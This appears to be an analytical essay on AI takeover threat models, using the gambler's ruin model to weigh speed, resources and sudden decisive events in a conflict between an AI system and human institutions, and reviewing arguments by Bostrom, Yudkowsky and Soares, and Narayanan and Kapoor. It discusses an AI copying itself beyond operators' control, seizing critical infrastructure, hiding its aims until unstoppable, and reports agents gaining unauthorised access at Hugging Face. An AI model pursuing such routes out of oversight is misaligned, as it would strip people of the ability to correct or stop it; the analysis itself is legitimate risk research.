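Even an AI system that stays ahead 97% of the time may never win the conflict. A lead becomes decisive only if gains last after the opponent has countered the move that produced them. Russia used fibre-optic drones to help retake territory in Kursk, and it kept that territory after Ukraine copied the drones. By contrast, the Go program KataGo starts every game on an empty board, so its earlier wins give it no lead in the next one.

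Mathematicians study accumulating gains with a problem called gambler's ruin. Two sides hold N units between them, where a unit might be money, territory or computers. In each exchange, one unit passes from the loser to the winner, and the conflict ends when one side has everything. Suppose an AI system starts with i units and wins each exchange with probability p. Let r = (1 − p)/p. Its chance of taking everything is:

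(1 − r^i) / (1 − r^N)

At even odds, the chance is simply i/N. The table gives the results for an AI system that starts with 5 units against 20.

| Chance of winning each exchange | Chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 55% | 64% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 70% | 99% |

When each exchange has even odds, the side with more resources usually wins because it can survive a longer run of bad luck. If the side with fewer resources has even a modest advantage in each exchange, that advantage adds up over many exchanges, and the smaller side usually wins instead.

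If exchanges came at random moments and whoever was ahead always won, a system that responded thirty times faster than its opponent would win about 97% of exchanges. Even if it started with one unit of resources against 24, it would take everything about 97% of the time. On these assumptions, speed outweighs almost any difference in resources. This is probably the best formal argument that speed decides the conflict.

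The assumptions are demanding, however. At a 60% chance per exchange, the AI system gains an average of 0.2 units each time. The human side would cancel that gain if it could rebuild one unit every five exchanges. It could also avoid exchanges in areas where it is slow. At 60%, the contest lasts about 84 exchanges on average. That would take less than three months at one exchange a day, but seven years at one a month, and institutions might improve their odds a great deal in that time.

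### One loss that ends the conflict

In the gambler's ruin model, every loss is small. In a real conflict, a government might permanently shut down the AI system, or the system might seize something the government can't function without. Both possibilities change the result far more than their size suggests.

Suppose each round also carries a 1% chance of an event that ends the conflict immediately. The AI system again starts with 5 units against 20.

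| Chance of winning each exchange | No sudden end | 1% risk of permanent shutdown | 1% chance of outright victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 51% |
| 60% | 87% | 37% | 90% |

A 1% risk of shutdown removes most of the stronger AI system's advantage, because the system needs a long series of small gains to win and each one exposes it to that risk again. Larger stakes would shorten the conflict but wouldn't help. If five units changed hands each time, the system would have about a 36% chance of winning, because a single early defeat would eliminate it.

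The weaker AI system gains most from the possibility of sudden victory. With even odds in each exchange, it would normally lose the conflict four times out of five, but a 1% chance of a decisive blow raises its overall odds to slightly better than even. A slow institution could therefore have even odds in every routine exchange and still be in serious danger. To protect itself, it would have to find and guard the few things it could not survive losing, such as control of a power grid. Winning more routine exchanges would help much less.

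Each side can change these probabilities. The institution can keep its manual procedures working, and the AI system can copy itself to machines its operators don't control. The human side also consists of many institutions, so a loss that destroys one bank or ministry may leave others able to respond. That protection fails if they all depend on the same AI system or the same supplier.

### The published arguments about machine speed

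Published arguments about AI takeover rarely discuss counter-strategies in these terms, but most disagreements are about one of the numbered steps in the argument from speed to dominance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on the risks of advanced AI, effectively deny that every strategy has a counter humans could use (step 2). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to a chess player facing a far stronger program, who can be confident of losing but can't predict the winning moves. They expect a superintelligent system to use parts of reality that people don't understand well enough to defend. They also argue that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling such a system, so it couldn't recover from a first loss.

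Tseng and colleagues provide the best evidence against step 2, though they regard it as a warning about unreliable AI rather than a reason for comfort. KataGo was far stronger than any human and still made mistakes that an amateur could have corrected, so superhuman skill does not by itself remove practical counters. The result is little evidence about a system that could understand its own mistakes in general terms, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. They would also reply that a counter is useless if nobody survives long enough to find it.

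People who think about institutions disagree about step 4, that the AI system can answer a counter sooner than humans can spread it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. In a second version, technology advances at its real pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Both versions are meant to show that human judgement gets worse when events speed up but people can't think any faster.

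The comparison is useful, but it concerns the quality of human decisions in general, not a contest against an AI opponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also says AI advisers could help, and it recommends that institutions settle some questions before the acceleration begins. It argues that not everything depends on whether people align AI with human aims.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events would speed up so much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects arrive only as fast as organisations adopt it, and that organisations are especially slow to do so where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, an AI system that thinks quickly would seldom be able to act quickly on anything important. Their argument is strongest for a system that waits for permission, and weaker for one that breaks into computers, because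 that system doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about step 6, the inference from "humans cannot accumulate counters" to "the AI system prevails". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that goes from roughly human to far greater ability in minutes, hours or days. People would have little time to deliberate, and rival projects would have no time to catch up, so one system could gain a decisive advantage. He also describes a system that hides its aims while it is weak and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Such a system would avoid most of the exchanges in gambler's ruin and the risk of shutdown they bring. Bostrom accepts that the physical world would seem very slow to a fast mind, and he expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects for that reason.

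Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of better tools rather than better brains, and they can use AI as another tool. An AI system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up while the stakes are still low. They also recommend limiting what each system can reach and building in ways to stop it.

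The incidents of 2026 fit neither account fully. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access at Hugging Face, so institutions do not always decide how much power an AI system gets. The behaviour showed up early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the staff who saw the warning in June let the test continue. But the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company eventually switched them off. Bostrom's argument depends on a system having dealt with the danger of being switched off before anyone recognises it as an opponent.
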